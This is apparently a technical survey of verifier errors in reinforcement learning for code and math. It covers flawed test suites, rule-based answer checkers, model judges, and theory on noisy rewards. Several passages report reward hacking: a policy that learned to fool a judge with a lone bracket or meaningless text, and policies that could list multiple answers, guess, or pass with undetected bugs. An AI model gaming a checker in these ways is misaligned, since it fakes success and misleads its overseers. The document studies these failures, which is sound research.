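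*CodeContests+* measured how many of the existing tests are valid. Altering an input at random can easily break the rules of the problem. For example, if the input is supposed to be a network without loops, changing one connection may create a loop, and then no correct answer exists. The researchers wrote validators with the help of a language model and ran them on all 1.18 million generated tests in CodeContests. Only 67.1% were valid. The AlphaCode researchers had required 30 correct solutions to agree on every generated test, but that evidently does not guarantee a valid input.

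*CodeContests+* then ran 1.72 million human submissions with known verdicts on 10,166 problems. On more than 4,000 of these problems, the CodeContests tests rejected at least 90% of the correct submissions and at least 90% of the wrong ones. Their FPR is low only because they reject nearly every program. Their Youden index, the share of correct solutions accepted minus the share of wrong ones accepted, lies between −0.1 and 0.1, so their verdicts are almost useless for telling correct programs from wrong ones. *CodeContests+* attributes this to the invalid tests and the lack of custom comparison programs for problems with several correct answers.

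This is hard to reconcile with the results of He and colleagues, who found that CodeContests' tests accepted between 84% and 93% of the correct programs that models wrote for Codeforces problems. Those rates would have been impossible if the tests for four in ten of those problems had rejected nearly every correct program. He and colleagues used only 600 Codeforces problems, all of which also appear in TACO and HardTests, while *CodeContests+* drew on the whole dataset. The most likely explanation is that the broken problems are concentrated among those that He and colleagues left out.

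The replacement tests in CodeContests+ come from two language-model agents. One writes a program that generates inputs, and about 20 commands that run it to produce small, large and awkward cases. The other writes a validator, a program that checks whether each input follows the problem's rules. When an input breaks a rule, the first agent receives the error message and revises its generator. The validator must accept the examples in the problem statement, which exposes many mistakes in it, but nothing reveals a rule that is missing from the validator.

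The paper reports how many problems have a test suite that accepts at least 90% of the correct submissions and rejects at least 90% of the wrong ones, rather than a single FPR for the new tests. CodeContests+ has almost twice as many such problems as CodeContests when it uses an average of 98 tests per problem. It still has over 80% more when it uses only 25 tests per problem, a quarter as many as CodeContests, so the quality of the tests mattered more than their number. The researchers released these problems as a separate subset and used it to train a model. The FPR is at most 10% on every problem in the subset, though only for the kinds of mistakes that people make.

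### Cleaning CodeContests with known right and wrong solutions

Chambon, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning for Code Optimization*, went further and discarded most of CodeContests to produce a cleaned version called DMC-Optim. They wanted to reward programs for speed as well as correctness, so they needed tests that reject wrong programs and run long enough to time. The original tests took 0.088 seconds on average.

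The procedure uses human submissions with known verdicts as controls. Chambon and colleagues first ran the submissions on the original tests to confirm the verdicts and find wrong programs that passed. A language model then wrote ten input generators for each problem. The researchers took 15 inputs from each generator and kept those on which the human solutions agreed.

When a supposedly correct submission fails a new test, the cause is often unclear. The test may be invalid, the submission may be mislabeled, or the problem may be unsuitable for automatic checking. Chambon and colleagues therefore removed tests that caused too many crashes or timeouts, submissions whose results contradicted their labels, and problems with few correct solutions or many false positives. This left 2,723 of the 12,275 problems. They describe this as giving up coverage to get cleaner labels.

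Stricter tests that also reject some correct solutions can make a verifier better by one measure and worse by another. Suppose new tests lower a problem's FPR from 20% to 5% but also lower the share of correct solutions they accept from 100% to 80%. The Youden index gets worse, falling from 0.80 to 0.75. But for a policy that solves the problem in 10% of its attempts, the share of accepted solutions that are wrong improves, falling from 64% to 36%. The dispute over amplification is partly about which measure matters more for training.

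The published error rates for these datasets use different denominators, so they can't be compared directly. Since 2025, published error rates for accepted programs have counted slow programs as wrong.

| Dataset and programs checked | Denominator | Rate | Year |
|---|---|---|---|
| APPS | 50 accepted programs, one per problem | 60% wrong, 70% wrong or too slow | 2022 |
| CodeContests validation problems, original tests | 50 accepted programs, one per problem | 62% wrong, 88% wrong or too slow | 2022 |
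| CodeContests validation problems, with added tests | 50 accepted programs, one per problem | 4% wrong, 46% wrong or too slow | 2022 |
| CodeContests, Qwen2.5-Coder 7B, Codeforces | Accepted programs | 55% | 2025 |
| TACO, Qwen2.5-Coder 7B, difficult Codeforces problems | Accepted programs | 90% | 2025 |
| TACO, Qwen2.5-Coder 7B, difficult AtCoder problems | Accepted programs | 74% | 2025 |
| TACO, GPT-4o, difficult AtCoder problems | Accepted programs | 36% | 2025 |
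| HardTests, GPT-4o, difficult AtCoder problems | Accepted programs | 15.5% | 2025 |
| HardTests method without reference solutions, AtCoder | All wrong programs | 17.7% | 2025 |
| CodeContests, over 4,000 of 10,166 problems | All wrong human submissions to a problem | At most 10%, but at most 10% of correct ones accepted too | 2025 |
| CodeContests+, selected subset | All wrong human submissions to a problem | At most 10% | 2025 |
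| TACO-verified with the *Themis* tests | All wrong programs, written for the purpose | 7% | 2026 |

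## Mathematical answer checkers: few wrong answers accepted, many correct ones rejected

Mathematical answer checkers compare a response with a known reference answer, so they avoid a problem with test suites for code, which accept wrong programs because no list of inputs exposes every fault. But they can fail to recognize a correct answer, because the same number or formula can be written in many ways. Rule-based checkers accept very few answers whose value differs from the reference, but they reject between 5% and 22% of a strong model's correct answers on common training sets. Language models used as judges recognize some of the correct answers that the rules miss, but they tend to accept more wrong ones. In one set of training runs, the policy learned to fool a judge with a single bracket.

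### How a rule-based checker reaches its verdict

Training prompts usually ask the model to put its final answer in `\boxed{}`, a command in the typesetting language LaTeX that draws a frame around a formula. The checker first looks for this box. Cai, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers*, used a checker that reads only the last box in the response. Suppose the reference answer is 1/2 and the response ends with `\boxed{ 0.50 }`. The checker extracts the contents and normalizes them by removing the spaces, leaving "0.50".

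*Where the Verifier Fails* audited four checkers, one of which makes up to three comparisons. The first compares the two answers as text, so "0.50" doesn't match "1/2". The second converts both to numbers and accepts the answer if the difference is within a set tolerance. Both are 0.5 here, so the checker accepts. If the answers aren't plain numbers, the third comparison uses SymPy, a symbolic algebra program, to test whether the two expressions are equal. It can show that $(x+1)^2$ equals $x^2+2x+1$, typically by subtracting one from the other and simplifying the difference to zero.

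Each comparison runs only if the previous ones found no match, so adding one can turn rejections into acceptances but never the reverse. This reduces false negatives but can introduce false positives.

Small choices in these steps have large effects. The audit rewrote 4,990 reference answers without changing their meaning, and the four checkers accepted between 53.8% and 95.2% of the rewrites. Math-verify accepted the fewest when set to read plain expressions. In its default LaTeX setting it accepted 79.9%, and 93% of its failures involved spaces or punctuation. It could accept an expression and reject the same expression followed by a full stop. The checker with three comparisons never rejected a rewrite, but it returned no verdict on 12.7% of them. These percentages apply to the audit's rewrites, not to ordinary responses, which presumably contain fewer stray line breaks.

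### How many correct answers the rules reject

Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *From Accuracy to Robustness*, measured both kinds of error on four training sets: MATH, DeepScaleR, ORZ-Math and Skywork-OR1. They took 1,000 problems from each and collected 8,000 responses from four models, two per problem. GPT-4o labelled each response by comparing its answer with the reference. Two people labelled 1,000 responses in the same way, including 200 to science questions, and their labels agreed closely with GPT-4o's (a Cohen's kappa of 0.93, where 1 is perfect agreement).

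The researchers then ran three widely used checkers on the responses from DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B, a strong reasoning model. The table shows the share of correct responses that each checker accepted, which the paper calls recall:

| | MATH | DeepScaleR | ORZ-Math | Skywork-OR1 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verl | 92% | 86% | 89% | 78% | 86% |
| Qwen-Math | 95% | 94% | 94% | 86% | 92% |
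| math-verify | 95% | 94% | 95% | 88% | 93% |

Verl's checker mostly compares text, while the other two also interpret LaTeX, which probably explains the gap. Recognizing some of the rejected answers as correct requires knowledge that none of the rules contain. For example, in a question about an angle, 45° was rejected because the reference answer was π/4, the same angle in radians.

The checkers accepted wrong answers far less often than they rejected correct ones. At most 1.2% of the responses they accepted were wrong, and the worst case was math-verify on Skywork-OR1. The FPR is instead the share of wrong responses that are accepted. The paper's other figures suggest that roughly two-thirds of the responses in this set were correct, which would put the FPR at about 2%. Weak test suites for code often have an FPR several times as high.

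These precision figures do not account for errors in the reference answers, because GPT-4o compared answers with references and did not solve the problems. A wrong answer that matched a wrong reference would have counted as correct.

Checkers reject correct answers more often as models get stronger and problems get harder. On average, they accepted 92% of correct answers from the two reasoning models, a lower share than for the two weaker models. On WebInstruct-Verified, a set of questions from physics, finance and other fields, the three checkers accepted 35% to 58% of correct responses. Answers in that set are longer and more varied, so rules written for mathematics do not work well on them.

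Xu, Li and colleagues (2025) report a much higher figure for wrong rejections in *TinyV*. They generated four responses to each of about 250,000 problems. A rule-based checker called Prime Verifier rejected 226,000 responses that had a boxed answer. Two language models agreed that 87,000 of these, or 38.5%, were correct. The researchers read 200 of the 87,000 and disagreed with the models about only one.

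The 38.5% is a share of rejected responses, although the paper's abstract presents it as a share of all responses. The false-negative rate is instead the share of correct responses that the checker rejected. If nearly all of the million responses had a boxed answer, the checker accepted about 774,000, and the false-negative rate was about 10%, which is close to what Huang and colleagues measured.

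The most common cause of wrong rejections was ordinary language in the answer or the reference, followed by differences in formatting and notation, such as an interval written as an inequality. When Xu and colleagues trained two models on 5,000 difficult problems, the checker wrongly rejected about 20% of all rollouts. Early in training, it rejected every rollout from one model on about 50% of the problems, but every rollout was wrong on only 35%. GRPO learns nothing from a group in which every rollout is rejected, so the checker's mistakes removed the training signal on about 15% of the problems.

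### Wrong answers that the rules accept

Gupta and Joshi point to one case in which a rule-based checker accepts wrong answers every time. It comes from the numerical comparison in *Where the Verifier Fails*. The checker there uses a relative tolerance, so the error it allows grows with the reference. With a tolerance of $\tau = 10^{-4}$, it accepts an answer $a$ for a reference $r$ if

$$|a - r| \le \tau\,|r|$$

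For an answer that is off by one, the left side is 1, so the checker accepts it whenever $r$ is at least $1/\tau$, or 10,000:

| Reference | Largest error accepted | Is an answer that is off by one accepted? |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.00005 | No |
| 100 | 0.01 | No |
| 9,999 | 0.9999 | No |
| 10,000 | 1 | Yes |
| 1,000,000 | 100 | Yes |

The audit confirmed this with 1,287 answers that were off by one. The checker rejected all 1,081 with a reference answer below 10,000 and accepted all 206 with a larger one. The overall FPR of 16.0% is therefore just the share of these answers that had larger references. The other three checkers rejected every off-by-one answer.

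A tolerance makes sense for decimals, where two correct calculations can differ in the last digit, but not for counting problems, where the answer is an exact whole number and being off by one is a typical mistake. On a problem with a large answer, GRPO would reward a miscount as much as the correct count and so could never correct it. Switching to a fixed tolerance moves the fault to small numbers. With a tolerance of 0.001, for example, an answer of 0.0015 would pass for 0.001. Requiring whole numbers to match exactly avoids both errors. Tests on AIME, an American competition often used as a benchmark, would not reveal the fault, because its answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999.

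A response can also get past a checker by listing several answers. Suppose a problem asks for the larger solution of $x^2 - 5x + 6 = 0$, which is 3, and the response gives "2 or 3". A checker that looks for the reference value anywhere in the response would accept this. Ray's ten false positives from math-verify were similar, since each response mentioned the right value without giving it as the final answer. A policy trained against such a checker could improve its chances of reward by naming every plausible answer. The rule that Cai and colleagues used prevents this when the answers are in separate boxes, because only the last box counts. However, a response that boxes the right answer and then boxes a side calculation gets no reward.

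A wrong reference answer can also cause a false positive, but only if the policy gives the same wrong answer. More often, a wrong reference causes a false negative, because the checker rejects the correct answer.

### Correct answers from guesses or invalid reasoning

An answer checker compares only the final answer, so a lucky guess earns the same reward as a correct derivation. This matters more when fewer answers are possible. If eight rollouts all guess at random, the chance that at least one earns the reward is 99.6% on a yes-or-no question, 90% on a multiple-choice question with four options, and 0.8% on an AIME problem.

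GRPO compares each reward with the group's average, so guessing among four options is reinforced, on average, only on questions that the other rollouts answer correctly less than 25% of the time. Multiple-choice questions that are too hard for the policy are therefore the most likely to train it to guess.

Invalid reasoning can also lead to a correct answer. A pupil who simplifies 16/64 by crossing out the two sixes gets the right answer, 1/4, but the same method wrongly turns 13/34 into 1/4. An answer checker would accept the 16/64 solution, and GRPO would make all of it more likely, including the crossing out.

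Gupta and Joshi note that whether this counts as a false positive depends on what the designer wants to reward. The checker has made no mistake if only the final answer matters, but it has accepted a wrong solution if people will rely on the reasoning, as in a proof or a worked solution for students. The published error rates for answer checkers are based on the final answer alone, so they count none of these cases. Code has no direct equivalent, because the program is the whole solution and a flaw in its logic can make it fail on some input.

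*When Is Proof-Step Verification Worth Its Cost?* (2026) provides some evidence on how common invalid reasoning is. A language model audited the reasoning in 105 responses to 47 questions from GPQA, a set of graduate-level multiple-choice science questions. The final answer matched the key in 92 responses (87.6%), but the auditors accepted the reasoning in only 64 to 71 (61.0% to 67.6%), depending on how the paper combined this audit with a second, partial one. Even if 71 is the right count, at least 21 of the 92 responses with a matching answer (23%) had reasoning that failed the audit.

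This figure warrants considerable caution. Models rather than people judged the reasoning, and the text they saw omitted some intermediate results, so they may have rejected sound arguments. Two auditors, one from the GPT family and one based on Claude, both judged 57 of the 105 responses and agreed on 46. But all 105 had already passed the paper's own procedure for checking steps, so unfiltered responses might do worse. The questions are also multiple-choice, which makes it easier to be right for the wrong reason than in most mathematics problems.

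In training, an invalid method like crossing out digits earns less reward over many problems than a sound one, because it rarely gives the right answer. The difference is smallest for flawed arguments that usually work, such as finding a pattern in the first few cases and assuming that it continues. Some researchers instead use process reward models, which are trained to score each step, but these also have false positives. Gupta and Joshi cite a study in which a policy trained against one of these models lost 43% of its gain in reward when the researchers only rephrased its responses.

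### Language models as judges

A language model that reads the response and the reference can recognize that 45° equals π/4 without a rule for it. The price is more acceptances of wrong answers, though how many more varies greatly between judges. In an appendix to their paper, whose main subject is a correction to the training update for known error rates, Cai and colleagues counted the errors of a rule-based checker and a model judge on responses by Qwen2.5-Math-7B to the 500 problems of MATH-500:

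| | Rule-based checker | Model judge |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong responses accepted | 0 | 168 |
| Correct responses rejected | 52 | 81 |
| Wrong acceptances as a share of all 500 | 0% | 33.6% |
| Wrong rejections as a share of all 500 | 10.4% | 16.2% |

The paper describes these percentages as marginal rates, or shares of all 500 responses. The FPR is higher because it counts only the wrong responses in the denominator. The paper's main results give the same model a score of 52% on MATH-500 before training. If the 500 responses were also 52% correct, with 260 right and 240 wrong, the judge's FPR was 70%, and the rule-based checker rejected 20% of the correct responses.

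The judge misjudged 249 of the 500 responses, roughly as many as a coin toss would. Its Youden index cannot have been above 0.04, however many of the responses were correct. One response that it accepted miscopied the sum 1 − 2 + 3 − 4 + … + 99 − 100, which equals −50, and then repeatedly printed an empty box. The error count may be unusually high because the responses came from an untrained model, which produces more malformed responses like this one than a model later in training.

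In the paper's example of a wrong rejection, the rule-based checker rejected 0.028672 because the reference answer was 448/15625, which is the same number. This is puzzling because the paper elsewhere describes its checker as comparing numerical values, so it should have accepted the answer.

Cai and colleagues trained four models with each kind of reward. All four averaged higher on six benchmarks when trained with the rule-based checker than with the judge, by 1.2 to 11.5 percentage points. Training with the judge lowered Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct's score from 12.6% to 8.7%.

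Unlike models that lean towards accepting answers, AceMath-7B-RM, a reward model cited by Gupta and Joshi, accepted only 2.0% of incorrect responses but rejected 39.2% of correct ones.

Huang and colleagues used judges more cautiously. Their hybrid verifier runs a rule-based checker first and passes the judge only the responses that the checker rejects, so the judge can add acceptances but not remove any. They trained Qwen2.5-7B with GRPO, using math-verify alone or together with one of three judges. The first was DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B without further training. The second was the same model fine-tuned on about 20,000 of its own verdicts that agreed with GPT-4o. The third was general-verifier, which other researchers had fine-tuned as a judge. The table gives the best score in each run. For the two mathematics sets, this is an average over six benchmarks, and for WebInstruct-Verified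 it is the score on the GPQA-Diamond science questions.

| Verifier | DeepScaleR | Skywork-OR1 | WebInstruct-Verified |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | 41.0 | 41.0 | 36.4 |
| math-verify alone | 55.0 | 58.7 | 41.4 |
| With the judge that was not fine-tuned | 57.3 | not reported | not reported |
| With general-verifier | 57.0 | 60.6 | 45.0 |
| With the judge that they fine-tuned | 55.6 | 55.5 | 35.9 |

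The first two judges improved on the rules alone, presumably because they accepted correct answers that math-verify had rejected. The judge that the researchers fine-tuned was barely better than the rules alone on DeepScaleR and worse on the other two sets. During each run, GPT-4o graded samples of the policy's responses to estimate the true reward. With the fine-tuned judge on DeepScaleR, the training reward rose sharply above GPT-4o's grade after about 450 steps. The estimated true reward then fell steeply, and so did the benchmark scores, though the table doesn't show this because it reports the best point in each run. The policy had learned to submit a single character such as "{", or a long stretch of meaningless text, and the judge accepted it. The training reward and GPT-4o's grade also diverged after about 400 steps on Skywork-OR1 and about 200 on WebInstruct-Verified.

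The policy did not exploit math-verify in these runs, and the rule-based reward stayed close to GPT-4o's grade throughout. A lone bracket doesn't match any reference under text, numerical or symbolic comparison.

Error rates measured before training did not predict this problem. On DeepScaleR, 1.7% of the responses accepted by the hybrid with the fine-tuned judge were wrong, compared with 1.4% for the hybrid with the judge that was not fine-tuned. The fine-tuned judge was more accurate on the responses that math-verify had rejected. Both error rates come from ordinary responses, almost none of which consist of a single bracket.

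Huang and colleagues therefore tested the judges with 13 kinds of deliberately bad answer to 471 problems. The fine-tuned judge accepted bare symbols 29.5% of the time, while xVerify-3B, which gives its verdict without first writing out any reasoning, accepted them 0.2% of the time. The researchers suggest that xVerify is harder to fool because a bad answer can steer the reasoning that the other judges write. In a further training run with xVerify in the hybrid, the reward stayed within 0.004 of GPT-4o's grade.

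Larger judges generally did better in these tests, but a large judge can still accept many bad answers. Qwen2.5-72B accepted 1.2% of the bad answers on average, but Gupta and Joshi cite a study in which the same model accepted single symbols and stock opening phrases 66.8% of the time. The two studies used different bad answers and probably gave the judge different instructions, so a judge that does well in one setup may not do well in another.

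The judge that was not fine-tuned also accepted bare symbols 23.6% of the time, almost as often as the fine-tuned one, but the policy never exploited this. Huang and colleagues suspect that their policy was too weak to find the trick. That is hard to reconcile with the other runs, in which the same policy found a very similar trick against the fine-tuned judge. Chance may have played a part, since a policy can only learn from a bare bracket after it happens to submit one and the judge accepts it.

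## The view that verifier errors mostly slow training

Rad and colleagues argue that even if a verifier accepts 30% of wrong solutions, training on its verdicts won't teach the policy to write them, as long as the verifier accepts correct solutions more often. Wrong solutions then get a lower average reward than the group as a whole. The argument assumes random errors, meaning that the chance of a wrong verdict depends only on whether the solution is correct.

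### How the group average cancels the reward for wrong solutions

As before, $t$ is the share of correct solutions that the verifier accepts and $f$ is the FPR. A correct solution earns $t$ on average and a wrong one earns $f$. Cai and colleagues express this as a single formula, where $r^*$ is the true reward (1 for a correct solution and 0 for a wrong one) and $r$ is the reward from the verifier:

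$$\mathbb{E}[r \mid r^*] = f + J r^*, \qquad J = t - f$$

$J$ is the Youden index. Every solution gets the constant $f$ on average, and correct ones get $J$ on top. If a share $c$ of the solutions is correct, the average reward is $f + Jc$. GRPO subtracts the group's average from each reward, which on average leaves

$$(f + J r^*) - (f + Jc) = J(r^* - c)$$

The constant $f$ cancels out. The remainder is the signal from a perfect verifier, $r^* - c$, multiplied by $J$.

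For example, take an FPR of 0.3 and a false-negative rate of 0.1, so that $t = 0.9$ and $J = 0.6$, and a policy that solves the task in a quarter of its attempts:

| | Perfect verifier | Verifier with errors |
|---|---|---|
| Average reward of a correct solution | 1 | 0.9 |
| Average reward of a wrong solution | 0 | 0.3 |
| Average reward of all solutions | 0.25 | 0.45 |
| Correct solution, relative to the average | +0.75 | +0.45 |
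| Wrong solution, relative to the average | −0.25 | −0.15 |

Both differences shrink to 60% of their original size but keep their signs. A wrong solution that the verifier accepts still gets a positive advantage. But the verifier rejects 70% of wrong solutions, and over many groups the rejections outweigh the acceptances.

GRPO also divides by the standard deviation of the rewards, and Gupta and Joshi note that this adds a further factor. In a large group the standard deviation is $\sqrt{q(1-q)}$, where $q = f + Jc$ is the share of solutions that the verifier accepts. With the same error rates as above, the strength of the learning signal relative to a perfect verifier depends on how often the policy solves the task:

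| Share of solutions that are correct | 1% | 5% | 25% | 50% | 90% | 99% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Signal relative to a perfect verifier | 0.13 | 0.28 | 0.52 | 0.61 | 0.49 | 0.19 |

With a perfect verifier, a rare success gets a very large advantage because the standard deviation of the rewards is small. False positives keep the standard deviation high, so a rare correct solution gets a smaller advantage. False negatives have a similar effect on tasks that the policy almost always solves. Dividing by the standard deviation never reverses the direction of learning, but it makes random errors slow training most on very hard and very easy tasks, by much more than $J$ alone suggests.

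### A model of competing solution types

Rad and colleagues turn this into a theory of a whole training run. They assume that the policy's solutions to a given task fall into a few types, such as two correct methods and three different mistakes, and that each update moves probability from one type to another. In the simplest version there is one correct type and one wrong type. If $p$ is the probability of the wrong one, it changes over time as

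$$\frac{dp}{dt} = -\eta\,\frac{J}{\sigma(p)}\,\big[p(1-p)\big]^2$$

where $\eta$ is the learning rate and $\sigma(p)$ the standard deviation of the rewards. Everything on the right except $J$ is positive, so the sign of $J$ determines the direction. If $J$ is positive, wrong solutions become rarer and eventually disappear. If $J$ is zero, training has no direction, and only chance moves the policy. If $J$ is negative, wrong solutions take over. The equation also shows a limit that applies to perfect verifiers too: when $p$ is exactly 1, nothing changes, because a policy that never writes a correct solution has nothing to reinforce.

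When there are several correct methods and several kinds of mistake, and $J$ is positive, the correct method that was most common at the start displaces the others. The mistakes become more evenly spread, because the most common ones decline fastest. A wide variety of rare mistakes therefore takes longer to disappear than a single common one.

Rad and colleagues sum up their result as "rate, not fate" and estimate that a $J$ of 0.5 roughly doubles the number of training steps. Their equations imply a longer delay late in training. If the verifier accepts every correct solution, $p$ eventually falls as the inverse square of training time, as it does with a perfect verifier. If the verifier rejects some correct solutions, $p$ eventually falls in inverse proportion to time. Reducing a small remaining error to a quarter then multiplies the total training time by four, compared with two for a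 perfect verifier. A run with a fixed budget may therefore end with a less accurate policy, even if a longer run would have caught up.

Many training runs also include a KL penalty, which grows as the policy moves away from the starting model. In the theory, training then settles where the penalty and the reward balance, and a lower $J$ leaves more wrong solutions at that point. Random errors therefore lower the final accuracy of these runs, however long they continue.

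The condition that $J$ be positive is easy to meet. HumanEval's original tests accepted 51% of GPT-4's wrong programs, but $J$ would still be near 0.5 if they also accepted nearly all the correct ones. More than 4,000 CodeContests problems are exceptions, with a $J$ between −0.1 and 0.1, and the theory predicts that a policy would learn almost nothing from them. On the other problems, it predicts that false positives become rarer as the policy improves.

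### Testing the theory on code

Rad and colleagues tested these predictions by training Qwen2.5-3B on 10,239 Python problems. They treated the problems' test verdicts as correct and flipped some at random. Each run used GRPO with groups of eight and no KL penalty, and made two passes through the problems. The table shows the share of 594 other problems that the policy solved on its first attempt, averaged over five runs. Before training, this share was 12.8%.

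| $J$ | FPR | False-negative rate | Solved after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0% | 0% | 20.8% |
| 0.7 | 20% | 10% | 18.6% |
| 0.3 | 0% | 70% | 16.0% |
| 0.3 | 70% | 0% | 14.6% |
| 0.0 | 50% | 50% | 13.4% |
| −0.1 | 60% | 50% | 0.2% |

As predicted, the policy improved when $J$ was positive, barely changed when it was zero and got much worse when it was slightly negative. Noisy runs were still less accurate than clean ones after two passes, so the experiment does not show that they eventually catch up. Rad and colleagues say they remain agnostic about the long run.

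False positives did more harm than false negatives in the two runs with a $J$ of 0.3. Rad and colleagues' convergence rates suggest the opposite, although they say the rates support this result. The slower late decline applies to verifiers that reject correct solutions, but that setting did better here.

The standard deviation is a better explanation. On a task that the policy solves 12.8% of the time, the verifier with only false negatives accepts about 4% of solutions, all of them correct. The verifier with only false positives accepts about 74%, most of them wrong. In a large group, the first verifier gives a learning signal 2.3 times as strong as the second's. In groups of eight, its signal is only about 25% stronger, because it often rejects all eight rollouts and the policy learns nothing. By the same calculation, false negatives should do more harm than false positives once the policy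 solves a task more than half the time. The finding that false positives are worse may therefore apply only to difficult tasks.

### Larger models with flipped rewards

Lv, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *The Climb Carves Wisdom Deeper Than the Summit*, found that training could still work with far more errors. They trained Qwen2.5-7B on 57,000 mathematics problems with PPO. They flipped the reward of every rollout for a random share of the questions, so wrong answers earned 1 and correct ones 0. The constant $f$ cancels with PPO too if its estimate of the expected reward is accurate.

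Without flips, the model's score on MATH-500 rose from about 5% before training to a peak of 75.85%. With flips on 40% of questions, which gives a $J$ of 0.2, it still reached 72.02%. With flips on 50% of questions, where $J$ is zero, training failed.

The small loss at 40% may be better evidence about the model than about the theory. In another run, Lv and colleagues ignored the answers and rewarded 40 phrases common in reasoning, such as "First I need to". The score peaked at 70.21% before the responses became so long that the model ran out of space to answer. Lv and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning mostly brings out abilities the model acquired in pretraining. If so, the model needed little information about which answers were correct, and the experiment is weak evidence about tasks that require it to learn something new.

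MATH-500 is also a questionable benchmark for Qwen models. Gupta and Joshi cite a study in which random rewards raised the related Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score by 21.4 percentage points, compared with 29.1 points for correct rewards. In another study they cite, the same model could reconstruct 54.6% of the MATH-500 problems from the first 60% of each, while Llama-3.1-8B could reconstruct only 3.8%. This suggests that many of the problems were in the Qwen model's training data.

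Llama-3.1-8B also tolerated noise poorly. According to Gupta and Joshi, it collapsed when Lv and colleagues flipped 30% of the rewards, although the theory predicts slower learning without collapse at $J = 0.4$. Lv and colleagues attribute the collapse to Llama's weaker reasoning and consider such models of little practical interest. But the theory only requires the policy to solve a task occasionally, so the collapse is a counterexample to its general form. The prediction may have failed because the derivation describes averages. If a model rarely solves a problem, random rewards may do lasting damage before they average out.

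Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026), in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, tested flips on code. They trained Qwen3 8B with GRPO on 374 MBPP problems, using groups of 16. The reward was the share of the three tests that a program passed, and the researchers flipped all test results for a random share of the groups. The best scores on 90 other problems, averaged over three to six runs, were:

| Groups flipped | 0% | 10% | 20% | 30% | 40% | 50% |
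|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $J$ | 1.0 | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.0 |
| Best score | 90.0% | 89.4% | 89.6% | 88.0% | 81.7% | 59.9% |

The score before training was 48.7%. Plesner and colleagues also compared the runs at two fixed points late in training, to avoid relying on each run's best score. The loss in score was less than one percentage point for flip rates up to 20%, and 2.0 points at 30%. These estimates are uncertain. At 20%, the 95% confidence interval runs from a loss of 2.9 points to a gain of 1.8. A smaller experiment on GPQA, with one run per setting, gave scores of 60.0% without flips and 60.3% with 30% of groups flipped.

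At a 50% flip rate the test results carry no information, yet the score still rose by 11 points. The researchers gave a fixed penalty to responses without a properly marked block of code. The flips did not affect that penalty, so the policy could still learn to format its answers, which probably accounts for some of the improvement in the other runs too.

Flipping whole groups is a mild error. It reverses the sign of every advantage in the group but not its size, so with 30% of groups flipped, the other 70% still push the policy in the right direction at full strength. When Plesner and colleagues instead flipped 10% of individual rollouts, the best score fell to 86.4%, averaged over two runs, compared with 88.0% when 30% of whole groups were flipped, even though $J$ was twice as high. Lv and colleagues had expected the opposite, and flipped whole questions because they thought individual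 flips would only slow training.

The difference probably comes from groups in which every program is correct. If the researchers flip the rewards of the whole group, all 16 are still equal and the policy doesn't change. If they flip only one, that correct program gets an advantage of about −3.9. When each reward is flipped independently at a rate of 10%, at least one flips in 81% of such groups. These groups become more common as the policy improves, so individual flips add more and more uninformative random updates. $J$ alone therefore doesn't predict how much harm errors do, even when the errors are random.

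Gupta and Joshi also cite experiments by El Mansouri and colleagues in which randomly flipping individual rewards lowered scores by 0.2 to 30.7 percentage points, depending on the model. Those runs had a fixed length and a KL penalty, so the theory would predict lower final scores. They also lacked clipping, a standard limit on how far one update can move the policy, and restoring it recovered about 6 points.

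### Correcting for known error rates

If the error rates are known, the training update can take them into account. Cai and colleagues propose two ways of doing so. Their backward correction reverses the formula for the expected reward:

$$\hat r = \frac{r - f}{J}$$

With a false-positive rate of 0.3 and a false-negative rate of 0.1, an accepted solution gets $0.7/0.6 \approx 1.17$ and a rejected one gets $-0.3/0.6 = -0.5$. The verifier accepts a correct solution 90% of the time, so its corrected reward averages $0.9 \times 1.17 - 0.1 \times 0.5 = 1$. A wrong solution averages $0.3 \times 1.17 - 0.7 \times 0.5 = 0$. Both averages match the true reward. However, dividing by a small $J$ makes individual rewards very large, which makes training unstable.

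The forward correction needs only the false-negative rate, here 0.1, and gives accepted solutions a weight of 0.1 and rejected ones a weight of −0.9. The average weight is $0.9 \times 0.1 - 0.1 \times 0.9 = 0$ for a correct solution and $0.3 \times 0.1 - 0.7 \times 0.9 = -0.6$ for a wrong one. On average, the update therefore leaves correct solutions alone and makes wrong ones less likely, so its expected direction is the same as in training on the true reward. To estimate the false-negative rate during training, Cai and colleagues use a small language model to recheck a random sample of the rejected answers.

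Neither correction works if GRPO normalizes the rewards afterwards. The backward correction, for example, only shifts and rescales the rewards, and GRPO undoes both changes when it subtracts the average and divides by the standard deviation. Cai and colleagues therefore use the corrected values in place of GRPO's advantages.

Gupta and Joshi report gains of 1.2 to 2.8 percentage points over a rule-based reward when the errors came from real verifiers. They also report that uncorrected errors did more than slow training. In one experiment by Cai and colleagues, Llama-3.2-3B's score on ARC-C, a set of multiple-choice science questions outside the training task, fell from 73.9 to 43.9.

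Both corrections assume random errors. Zhu and Kang, whose work Gupta and Joshi summarize, replaced correct reference answers with the model's own wrong ones. The forward correction failed in this setting even when given the true error rates, because whether the verifier accepted a wrong answer depended on which one the model gave.

### When tests accept the same wrong program every time

Test suites for code have the same problem. Unless a program's behaviour varies between runs, it gets the same result from the same tests every time. The HumanEval program that sorts a list and then turns it into a set always passes the original tests, so no later rejection offsets the reward.

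Plesner and colleagues state that their controlled experiments do not model such persistent blind spots. Training ran for 260 steps of 48 problems each, so each of the 374 problems came up about 33 times. The researchers decided anew each time whether to flip the results, so a problem that got a misleading reward once usually got a correct one the next time.

To see what a persistent error can do, suppose that 20% of a policy's solutions to a task are correct, 20% contain a bug that the tests never catch, and 60% contain bugs that they always catch. The FPR is 25% (20 of the 80 wrong solutions in every 100) and $J$ is 0.75, so the theory for random errors predicts that wrong solutions will disappear. But the correct programs and those with the hidden bug both earn a reward of 1. Training eliminates the programs that the tests reject, and the other two kinds grow equally:

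| | At the start | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Correct solutions | 20% | 50% |
| Wrong solutions that pass | 20% | 50% |
| Wrong solutions that fail | 60% | 0% |
| FPR | 25% | 100% |
| $J$ | 0.75 | 0 |
| Wrong share of accepted solutions | 50% | 50% |

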